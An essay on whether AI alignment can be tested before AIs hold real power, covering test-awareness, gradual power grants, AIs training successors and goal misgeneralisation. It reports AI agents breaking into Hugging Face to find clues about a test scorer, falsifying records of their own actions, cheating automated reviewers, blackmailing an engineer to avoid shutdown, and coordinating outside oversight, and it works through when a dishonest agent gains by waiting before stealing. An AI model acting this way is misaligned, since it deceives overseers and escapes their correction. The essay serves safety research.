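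The damage was survivable, but not because of OpenAI's controls. Its agents had administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and used it mainly to look for clues about a test score. METR found that the activity fell sharply on 12 July because many runs had ended and the break-in had revealed little about the scorer. Hugging Face cut off access the next day. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done much more harm before anyone at OpenAI knew they were there.

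Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the incident was a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". One reason to take this seriously is that iterative deployment needs an accurate record of what agents have done, and in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had successfully falsified some of the record of their own actions. The forgeries METR found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated scorer rather than human readers, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more sophisticated ones.

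## Can an AI's conduct with real power be tested before it has any?

Investigators could study what the agents did inside Hugging Face because the company was able to cut them off. A powerful enough AI could keep its access even if people tried to cut it off. Its developers would want to know beforehand how it would behave with that much power, but the only fully realistic test is to give it that power, and they couldn't end the test if it went badly.

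Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide AI development into the period before any AI can kill its makers or resist correction and the period after. They argue that developers have to achieve alignment, meaning that the AI acts as they want, during the first period. That alignment must last into the second, whose conditions no survivable experiment can fully reproduce.

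Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that you are thinking of making your colleague Bob dictator of your country, and that you first test him as mock dictator of your town. But as a real dictator Bob could order the army to intimidate parliament, while in the trial he can only abuse pretend powers in front of neighbours who can still beat him up and refuse him the job.

Good behavior in the trial is only weak evidence that Bob is honest. Suppose he would behave well in it 99% of the time if he were honest, and 95% of the time if he were waiting for real power. If you thought beforehand that the two were equally likely, a clean record should raise your confidence in his honesty from 50% to 51%.

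Holding real power and holding staged power are different states, even if they look the same. But a policy can respond only to its inputs. If a staged opportunity gave a network exactly the same inputs as a real one, the network would be equally likely to misbehave in both, and the staged test would work. The argument therefore needs four premises:

1. The AI can tell real power from staged power.
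2. It behaves differently when the power is real.
3. Evidence from weaker systems and lower stakes doesn't carry over well enough to predict that behaviour.
4. The change comes before anyone can correct it.

Anyone who can show that one of these is false for a particular AI escapes the conclusion for that AI.

### The 2022 list and the lost space probes

Yudkowsky made the argument in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) In the version on MIRI's website, he says that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI so intelligent that it would kill everyone if it were misaligned. They can learn many things from weaker systems beforehand, but they can't learn from a mistake that kills them. He concludes that nobody can train a dangerous AI by letting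 it act, checking whether it killed its operators and penalising it if so. The training has to happen at a safe level of capability, and its effects have to carry over to a dangerous one.

Four years later, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 4 May 2026) compared the problem to space flight. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) The essay's examples include two lost Mars missions.

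The Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update in November 1982 to protect its ageing battery. The engineers had made the lander's software replaceable so that they could correct mistakes, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and the lander could no longer receive corrections.

NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. In Yudkowsky's account of the leading explanation, fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded. NASA understood the relevant physics and chemistry almost perfectly, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months in space.

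These cases show that a repair mechanism can itself fail, and that a careful test can miss the condition that matters. They are little evidence of how often this happens, because Yudkowsky chose missions that ended badly. In the comments on the essay, a former aerospace engineer gives rough figures for cubesats, which are very small satellites often built by students. Until about 2009, around half of them never made contact after launch or lost it within days. That share later dropped to about 20%, partly because builders could buy parts that had already flown. First attempts seem to fail often, but experience with similar hardware helps a great deal.

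### Telling real options from staged ones

Developers could try to stage the critical moment by persuading a fairly weak AI that it is about to gain a decisive advantage, then training it not to take that advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this trains an AI that can be fooled into believing in weapons that don't exist. A stronger AI that had built a weapon or an escape route itself would understand it in detail. An AI that believes the staging is therefore not the one developers most need to test. If the AI sees through the staging, its behavior doesn't show what it would do with a real opportunity.

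Staging could still deter an AI that can't easily check whether an opportunity is real. Suppose developers stage 999 false opportunities for every real one. An AI that can't tell them apart should think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that any one is real. If it finds evidence that is 100 times as likely in a real case as in a staged one, the chance rises to about 9%, and a cautious AI might still hold back. If the evidence is a million times as likely, the chance rises to 99.9%. An AI that has built and tested its own escape route may well have evidence that strong.

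Evidence from current models is mixed on whether an AI can tell a test from a real situation. Newer models are better at recognising simulations, and high-stakes tests are especially hard to disguise. But in Anthropic's incidents, models attacked real organisations after persuading themselves that they were still in a simulation. An AI that makes this mistake may behave the same way with real power as it does in tests. The tests would then be more representative, but the AI could still be unsafe.

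Researchers can also try to change what the model believes instead of what it sees. *Propensities Please* (Ardy Haroen, Florian Lorkowski and Samuel Nellessen, summarised on LessWrong.ru's *Сборщик RSS-лент*) trains a model on synthetic documents to convince it that there is no effective oversight, so that it has a reason to act on preferences it would otherwise hide. The method doesn't need highly realistic surroundings. However, it works only if the model believes the documents, and a model that believes nobody is watching may still not know whether anybody could intervene.

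Yudkowsky and Soares accept that with a good enough theory of how the AI thinks, developers could predict what it would think if it saw a real chance to take over, or produce an equivalent mental state in the laboratory. But the developers would be relying on a theory whose first full test would be the situation they were trying to make safe. The AI's thinking may also have changed by then, especially if it has improved itself or built a successor.

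### Would real power change its behaviour?

Yudkowsky argues that you can't find out whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars, even if they haven't changed or become any cleverer by the time they get the billion, because they can work out for themselves when stealing is worthwhile.

This is convincing about a person who would steal under the right conditions, but an honest person would return both sums. Even if tests can't distinguish the two, it takes a separate argument to show that AIs are likely to be the dishonest kind. Carlsmith makes a similar point in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. Your first sip from a bottle of water is in a sense a critical try, because if the water contains deadly poison, you won't learn from your mistake. Nobody worries about it, because the water is almost certainly safe. How worried we should be about an AI also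 depends on how hard it is to give it motives that don't lead it to seek power. Yudkowsky thinks this is extremely hard, but he argues for that mainly in other writing.

An AI's behaviour could also change without any earlier deception. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines an AI that runs a whole research programme and spends its time in intense discussion with many copies of itself. It meets far more ideas and arguments than it did in testing, and some may change its aims. The commenter compares this to the difference between running a car for a day in a workshop and driving it for ten years through Texas dust and Canadian snow. Developers would have a better chance of noticing such a change, at least early on, because the AI wouldn't have been hiding anything at the start.

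Models' behaviour can depend on their surroundings, since OpenAI's models attacked far less often when they were set up like its public products. But that comparison changed the instructions and tools, and it doesn't show what the same models would do if they had more power and knew it.

### How much can weaker systems teach?

Most of the published disagreement is about this premise. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn something about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He says Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. According to excerpts collected by a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano expects plenty of feedback about what works, much as in ordinary research and development.

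Marks, another alignment researcher, objected to the 2022 list on similar grounds. He thinks AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to study the problem and try remedies. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get difficult technical projects right the first time, as with the moon landing, by learning enough in similar situations with lower stakes.

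Yudkowsky replies that he never said early experiments teach nothing. NASA learned a lot from earlier probes, and Mars Observer would have failed sooner without that knowledge. He thinks the question is whether developers can learn enough, and that the step from a safely testable AI to a superintelligence is much larger than the step from a vacuum chamber to space. Engineers also understand the inside of an AI far less well than NASA understood gases and valves.

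His 2022 list deals more directly with the idea of studying problems early. In the version on MIRI's site, he says that deliberately producing a future problem in the laboratory helps only to the extent that researchers

- foresee which problems will appear later,
- manage to produce those problems in weaker systems, and
- find solutions that still work when the problems appear in a dangerous system.

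He uses deliberate deception as an example. If it falls in the middle of the order in which alignment problems naturally appear, about half of them will appear only after it does. This is true by definition, so it isn't evidence of where deception falls in the order. If most other problems appear earlier, Marks's position looks much stronger.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Newtonian mechanics as an example of misleading early evidence. It made excellent predictions for everything people could test, but it would have failed for a payload sent to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. A theory can fail this way outside the range of its evidence, and the only warnings within the tested range were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury. Christiano's position depends on such warnings existing for AI and on developers taking them seriously.

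#### A dispute about quantity

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay conclude that the two sides disagree about how much of what developers learn from weaker systems will hold for stronger ones. One points out that the essay's arguments can't determine this amount for AI. Another cites forecasting research, in which almost nothing turns out to be completely unique, and says that anyone who predicts a sharp break needs a specific argument for it.

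In the same thread, Marks describes a series of capability levels, each with some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. He thinks preparation with weaker AIs can reduce these chances substantially. If the chance at level *i* is *p*ᵢ, given that none has happened yet, the chance of a catastrophe at some point is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

With five levels and a 10% chance at each, this comes to 41%. If preparation cuts the chance at each level to 5%, it falls to 23%. Yudkowsky could accept the formula and still disagree completely with Marks, because he would say the chance is close to 100% at the dangerous levels, with or without preparation.

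It also matters how the safeguards combine. Suppose developers have ten safeguards that worked on weaker systems, and each has an independent 90% chance of still working on a much stronger one. If safety requires all ten, the chance of success is about 35%. If any one is enough, failure is almost impossible. But safeguards may share a weakness. If there is a 20% chance that the AI learns a trick that defeats all of them, adding more safeguards with the same weakness can't raise the chance of success above 80%. So a developer who says that most of the safeguards will carry over also has to explain why they won't all fail together.

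### Would correction come too late?

Even if an AI starts to behave badly once it has real power, people may still be able to stop it. Carlsmith therefore asks when AIs would have what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four kinds:

| Advantage | Who could disempower humanity | Can people prevent it from arising? |
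|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI acting alone | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordinated | Several AIs able to act together | Harder, but blocking coordination may help |
| Short-term correlated | Many AIs seeking power at about the same time, without a shared plan | Harder still, because they don't need to coordinate |
| Long-term correlated | Many AIs seeking power over a longer period, without a shared plan | Easier than over a short period, because people can deal with each case in turn |

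Carlsmith thinks developers should try to ensure that no single AI ever has a unilateral advantage. If they succeed, one AI's misbehaviour need not be fatal, and people can learn from it. But holding back a superintelligent AI may require other superintelligent AIs, for example to defend computer networks or to supervise work that people can't follow. Together, those AIs might have the coordinated advantage. Carlsmith expects AIs to gain this advantage eventually if development continues unchecked. He suggests people could delay it by relying more on technologies they can verify and on AI tools that don't act as agents, and by limiting how AIs communicate.

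Limiting communication will be difficult, since the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion were supposed to work alone and still organised themselves on a message board. Their tasks were similar, which probably made cooperation easier, but a company that runs thousands of copies of a model on similar work creates the same conditions.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that using AIs to police one another also has to work the first time. Developers can rehearse it with weaker AIs, but the case that matters, with stronger AIs, will be different. Yudkowsky adds that AIs clever enough to bargain with one another could agree on a division among themselves that leaves people out.

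He also rejects the idea that gradual change guarantees enough time for correction. In 1940 the German army entered France through the Ardennes forest one unit after another. French commanders had expected the crossing to take at least three days, and more likely a week, long enough to move troops there. The Germans got through too quickly for that, and France couldn't use the lesson in the rest of the campaign. Similarly, whether gradual change leaves enough time to correct an AI depends on how fast it gains power compared with how fast people notice and respond.

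Yudkowsky's critics can reasonably say that France's mistake was about one particular speed, and that developers can control how quickly they hand over power.

### Handing over power in stages

Developers can expand an agent's power gradually by giving it a small budget, then a bank account, then authority to sign contracts, and watching what it does at each stage. The power is real from the start, so there is no simulation for the agent to detect. If it misuses the small budget, the developers lose a little money and learn of the problem before giving it more power.

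Some events of 2026 served as early stages of this kind, such as the UK AI Security Institute's tests on the live internet and OpenAI's limited internal use of its long-running model. They support Christiano and Marks in one respect, because bad behaviour appeared while people could still respond. But the cases differ in model, task and instructions as well as in the agents' authority, so they don't show how behaviour changes as authority grows. A better experiment would give the same agent the same task with real budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000.

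Even then, good behaviour with a small budget might not predict behaviour with a larger one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compares the problem to the fear that a bomb of a certain yield might ignite the atmosphere. Testing bombs with a tenth and then two tenths of that yield doesn't help unless the smaller explosions indicate what the larger one will do.

Would a dishonest agent give itself away at an early stage? Suppose it wants only to steal as much money as it can, always succeeds, and then gets no second chance. Each stage multiplies its budget by *g*, and there is a chance *q* that the developers replace it before the next stage. Stealing a budget of *B* now gains *B*. Waiting one stage gains (1−*q*)*gB* on average, so the agent does better by waiting if

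$$(1-q)\,g>1$$

If the budget doubles at each stage and the chance of replacement is 10%, then (1−*q*)*g* is 1.8 and the agent should wait, keeping a perfect record until it steals. Starting from Yudkowsky's $10, its budget passes a billion dollars after 27 doublings. The agent has about a 6% chance of lasting that long, but waiting until then is still worth about $78 million on average, compared with $10 for stealing at once.

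If the budget instead grows by 10% per stage and the chance of replacement is 20%, (1−*q*)*g* is 0.88, so the agent should steal at the first opportunity, when it can take only $10. Small steps and frequent replacement therefore make it more likely that a dishonest agent reveals itself while it can steal only a little. But a budget that grows by 10% takes 194 stages to pass a billion dollars, and a company with competitors will be tempted to move faster.

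This model is deliberately simple, and it fails if the agent cares about more than its own theft. An agent that expects its replacement to share its aims loses little by being replaced, so it may wait no matter how slowly its budget grows. But many bad agents won't plan this carefully. The agents in the 2026 incidents broke into real systems to find clues about a test score, and a patient schemer would be unlikely to do that. Gradual grants will probably expose impulsive or careless agents, but a clean record isn't strong evidence against patient ones.

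### Which premises could evidence settle?

Both sides have long worried that the evidence may arrive too late. In *To the extent we can set*, Yudkowsky (2016) replied to a suggestion that the difficulty of these problems was simply an empirical question. He said he was nervous about whether the disagreement would be testable "before the mission-critical stage".

Researchers can already test whether a given model can tell staged power from real power. They can mix staged opportunities with real but minor ones and ask the model which is which, or look in its internal workings for signs that it distinguishes them. The result applies only to that model, so they would have to repeat the test with every new one.

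They can also measure whether behaviour changes with real power, as long as the amount is small enough to take back. If conduct consistently worsened as budgets grew, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's premise. No decline would be weaker evidence against it, because an agent waiting for more power would also behave well.

To test transfer, developers could keep a record of forecasts. Before giving a new model a new kind of authority, they would use its predecessor's results to predict how it will behave, publish the prediction and then compare it with what happens. Twenty accurate forecasts across several large jumps in capability would make Christiano's position considerably more convincing. Forecasts that failed whenever a model gained a really new option would favour Yudkowsky's. Neither result would settle how an AI would behave once people could no longer control it, since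 all the forecasts would concern AIs that people could still control.

Developers can also directly measure how quickly they correct an agent. They can run unannounced drills in which an agent under their control exceeds its authority, and time how long staff take to notice, revoke its access and find any copies. OpenAI responded slowly before the Hugging Face attack, so it has plenty of room to improve. But these drills measure only how quickly staff can stop an agent that isn't seriously trying to prevent them.

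## Can the building of successor systems be rehearsed?

An AI can influence what happens after its developers replace it, even without money, passwords or authority, because it can help train its replacement. Suppose an old cleaning robot picks the example videos for the next one, and some of them show loose paper going in the bin. The old robot almost never gets into the study, so it hasn't thrown away any important papers itself. The new robot can open the study door, and the mistake first does damage when it goes in and throws away the papers there.

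When an AI helps build its successor, any harm comes a generation later from the successor, which by then may be helping to build a third system. This makes the harm harder to find than misuse of real power, which operators can look for in the AI's own actions. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If a flaw in the first had taken three months to show, the other two could already have inherited it. The retraining delay therefore has to be counted in generations as well as in decisions.

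There are also too few generations for statistics to help much. If six in a row turned out well, and each had the same independent chance of going wrong, developers could rule out only failure rates above 39% per generation with 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 good generations in a row. The assumption of an equal chance is also doubtful, since each system differs from the last. Yudkowsky and Soares note in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a successor will probably even work differently inside from the AI that researchers studied.

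### How much of the work AIs already do

Developers can already observe some of this work, because AIs do a lot of it under supervision. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which the research group Epoch AI devised and which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

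Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of it, and no measured area reached AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, and its own models made the ratings, which could bias the result because they were rating their own work. The share of work Claude led also doesn't show how much influence it had, since people could hand over a quarter of all research tasks and still make the few decisions that most shape the next model.

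OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in the same month that the company had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every one worked by a person in the research organisation. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. An AI classifier judged success, and only on tasks whose outcome it could determine. OpenAI says people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It also says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

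METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation, is the one close look outsiders have had. The Indian Express reports that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI, used mainly as an assistant, and sees some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing this evidence could show other developers how to go faster. He also summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important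 contributions to model training on its own.

There is plenty of data on some of the work. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were active at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and a monitor screened more than a billion of their decisions that month, blocking about one in 47,000. These records are a good sample of how Claude does research that people have assigned to it and can stop, but they contain very little about how it would choose a successor's goals or training if the choice were its own. A monitor that screens actions before they happen also can't detect how a training example will affect a model that doesn't exist yet.

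### AIs that repair other AIs

Anthropic researchers Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a limited version of the task in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods to correct ten faults in small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. The faults were sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, obedience to instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty.

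Five automated researchers worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any result. A monitor then checked the code, the method trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate evaluator scored the result. The researchers could read one another's results but couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

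The score on each benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training had closed:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{score before}}{\text{perfect score}-\text{score before}}$$

If a model goes from 0.60 to 0.80, it has closed half the distance to 1.0. For each fault, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks, which falls to zero if any one of them fails to improve. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They kept one benchmark hidden from the automated researchers, and the top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten faults. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly held up in Petri, an audit in which an AI stages conversations to provoke misbehaviour.

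For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety research contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it did, while the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison. The result shows that automated researchers can search quickly when every attempt gets a score within the hour, but it is weak evidence about who has the better judgement.

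This gives only limited support for trusting an AI to shape another, because the experimenters mostly didn't have to trust it. People had chosen the faults and the benchmarks, and a method counted only if the trained model passed. A second monitor also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues add that the AI wasn't trying hard to avoid detection.

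#### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Another experiment comes closer to building a successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on a general index of capability (158 compared with 156). Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reaches 72%.

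This is an impressive result for so little data, but the conditions were favourable. The early version had already been trained on some alignment-related data. The audit that produced the 65% had also guided the search, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The experimenters could also compare the outcome with a finished Opus 4.8, whereas developers of a new model have no finished version for comparison.

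An earlier attempt transferred less well. In April, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 found a method that worked extremely well on small open models but produced no statistically significant improvement in Anthropic's production Claude Sonnet. This comes from gentic.news' *Anthropic's Autonomous AI Researchers Ace Lab Test, Fail Production Transfer* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a report by The Decoder.

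### When nobody can score the result

Benchmarks exist only for faults that somebody already knows about. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when AIs also do the research that has no clear test of success. It describes a hypothetical sequence in which agent *N* works with people to gather evidence that agent *N*+1 isn't scheming. If the evidence looks good enough, the developers deploy agent *N*+1, which then helps assess agent *N*+2. The hope is that each step is small enough for the current agent to manage.

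Their worry applies even without sabotage. Somebody has to judge what a test on a weaker model implies for a stronger one, and human judgement on such questions is often wrong in consistent ways. An agent trained on people's approval will tend to make the errors that reviewers miss. Later experiments usually expose such mistakes in physics, but a mistake in alignment may not be exposed until a misaligned system has been released.

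The evidence may also be less independent than it looks. Tests, like safeguards, can share a weakness. If one agent designed them all around the same false assumption, a scheming model may pass every one. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when the researchers are AIs rather than people, because copies of a model share their weights and training.

Chen and colleagues accept the distinction between the two kinds of research and cite it as a reason their own task was comparatively safe to automate. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is weaker for the next generation or two, since developers learned of the 2026 failures in time to correct some of them. It is stronger for later generations, whose mistakes people might not survive or even recognise.

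### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A builder can also influence a successor without anyone intending it, the builder included. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one language model picks up a trait from another through data that seems to have nothing to do with the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment along these lines:

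1. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer containing anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
3. They trained a student on these numbers, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

In one test, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%. A person reading the numbers would have found nothing about wolves to remove.

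Subliminal learning occurs only under narrow conditions. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and student had to start from the same base model or be matched in behaviour. Nief and colleagues found the effect when they trained a small set of added weights, a common shortcut called LoRA, but not when they trained the whole network. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1. When they removed the standard opening instructions after training, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. They therefore call subliminal learning an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

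Other results make it harder to dismiss. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* (2026) found that a teacher model passed a trait to a student through faithful paraphrases of ordinary sentences, even when the sentences contradicted the trait. Teacher and student were again the same model, and filtering by content didn't catch the transmission. Dixit also found that synthetic records of agents' work could carry bad dispositions, even without the hostile actions.

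A new flagship model trained from scratch on a different network probably doesn't meet the condition of a shared base, but repairs to an existing model often do. In Chen and colleagues' study, 74% of the automated methods trained the target model on its own outputs, so teacher and student were the same model. Such a repair might fix the measured fault while preserving others that no benchmark covered. This is a conjecture, but developers could test it with few resources.

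### Many small generations

Developers can train more generations of a small-model lineage in a week than a company will produce of its flagship model in years. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, the experimenters gave a Qwen model a preference for owls, trained a fresh copy of the base model on numbers the first model generated, and repeated the step with each new model's numbers. All three lineages still showed the preference after ten generations.

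Experiments like this can estimate whether a trait fades or spreads. Let *r*₀ be how often it shows at the start and *m* the factor by which each generation multiplies it. While the trait is rare, its frequency after *n* generations is

$$r_n=r_0\,m^n$$

Suppose a fault appears in one reply in a million and each generation multiplies its rate by *m*. If *m* is one half, the rate falls to about one in a billion after ten generations. If *m* is 3, the rate is still only about one in 4,000 after five generations but reaches nearly 6% after ten. Anthropic has warned of the second pattern in its report on AI building itself. The Decoder quotes the company as saying that under full recursive self-improvement, rare misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood".

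Small lineages could plausibly answer several practical questions:

- **Filters.** Developers can plant a harmless trait and see whether a given filter removes it. A filter that fails on owls in a small model deserves little trust in a large one.
- **Detection.** They can plant a known flaw in the first generation's data without telling the auditors, then count how many generations inherit it before anyone notices.
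- **Repairs.** They can test whether a fix for a known fault survives later training and holds at several model sizes, and use the trend to predict the next size up before they build it.

Bad results from such experiments are more informative than good ones. A value of *m* below one for a small model's taste in animals doesn't establish that *m* is below one for a large model's willingness to deceive. The owl lineages also restarted from the same base each time, which real successors won't always do. The models acting as builders only wrote numbers, and people designed all the other steps.

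Testing whether an AI would use its position as a builder to preserve its own aims requires a model capable of doing so. Developers could put a frontier model in charge of a lineage of small models for 20 generations, let it choose the data and methods, and check whether its own preferences turn up in the students. Each generation would take little compute. But the builder might well recognise that a student with two billion parameters won't replace it, and behave differently when the student is its real successor.

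## Does good behaviour carry over to situations never trained on?

In situations developers can't collect data for in advance, a policy's behaviour depends on what it inferred from its training data. A large gap in coverage may do no harm if the policy learned roughly the rule its designers meant, but a policy that learned a different rule may look just as good in training.

### Several rules can fit the same data

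Plaut gives the example of a coffee robot that trains on clear surfaces and later finds a vase in its way. At least three rules would have produced perfect behaviour in training: make coffee without damaging anything, make coffee and ignore everything else, or make coffee and smash whatever is in the way. On a clear surface, all three lead to the same movements.

More training of the same kind doesn't help. Let *A* and *B* be two of these rules and *D* the training data. By Bayes' theorem,

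$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}$$

Both rules predict the data equally well, so the last fraction is 1, and even ten million cups of coffee leave the ratio unchanged. Neural networks don't literally calculate these probabilities, but a network that follows *A* earns the same reward in training as one that follows *B*, so the reward can't favour either. Which rule the robot learns then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to find some rules more easily than others.

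*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general lemma that if the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the different goal in new situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the agent keeps its skills and pursues the wrong goal competently. The lemma establishes only that this can happen, and experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

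### What CoinRun showed

The best-known experiment uses the video game CoinRun. Agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end ran past it when it was placed elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. The larger the share of these levels in training, the less likely the agents were to ignore the coin later.

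Surprisingly little variety in training was enough to solve the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coins were spread evenly over the last 20% of the level during training. The trained agent then went for coins anywhere in the level, even though four fifths of the possible positions had never appeared in training. It didn't need to see those positions, because running to the wall was no longer the same as fetching the coin in the levels it trained on.

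This is one of the better reasons for optimism about gaps in coverage. Training data need to include only some states where the intended rule and its rivals lead to different actions, which is a much weaker requirement than including every state a successor will reach. A few practice rooms with valuable papers on the floor might be enough to teach the cleaning robot to leave manuscripts alone in a study it has never entered. But designers have to think of the rival rule before they can include such states, and the CoinRun experimenters knew exactly what to vary.

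### Old goals persist

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether developers can predict which goal an agent will pursue in a new situation. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained most of the agents again with a second object. Finally, they tested each agent on every pair of 24 objects, for 100 episodes per pair. Some of the objects had a colour or shape the agent had never seen.

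Nothing in training had rewarded a consistent choice between two objects, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the choices as

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)}}$$

If *A* scores one point more than *B*, and *B* one point more than *C*, the agent should choose *A* over *B* 73% of the time and *A* over *C* 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the rest.

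The scores depended on an agent's entire training history. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents kept valuing features of their first goal even after a second stage of training that no longer rewarded those features. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the second goal's new features, so reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young built a simple model of how these preferences develop that predicted them well from the training history alone, even for types of training it had not been fitted to.

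These are tiny networks in toy mazes, but the result suggests that when developers train a system in stages, its behaviour in new situations is neither random nor fixed by the latest stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that language models similarly tend to revert to behaviour they learned in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

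Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own models. In tests with fictional dilemmas, some Claude 4 models acting as agents blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the models' safety training, the great majority of which consisted of ordinary chats without tools. That had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat, but it hadn't taught them how to behave as agents.

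Kutasov and colleagues think that in such a gap, the model treats the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as it expects an AI in that story would. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI had a name other than Claude. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a related hypothesis, that models trained on depictions of misaligned AIs may come to behave like them.

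The obvious repair is to train on similar dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues compared several ways of doing this with Claude Sonnet 4, using three tests in which the model had an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Average rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
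| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

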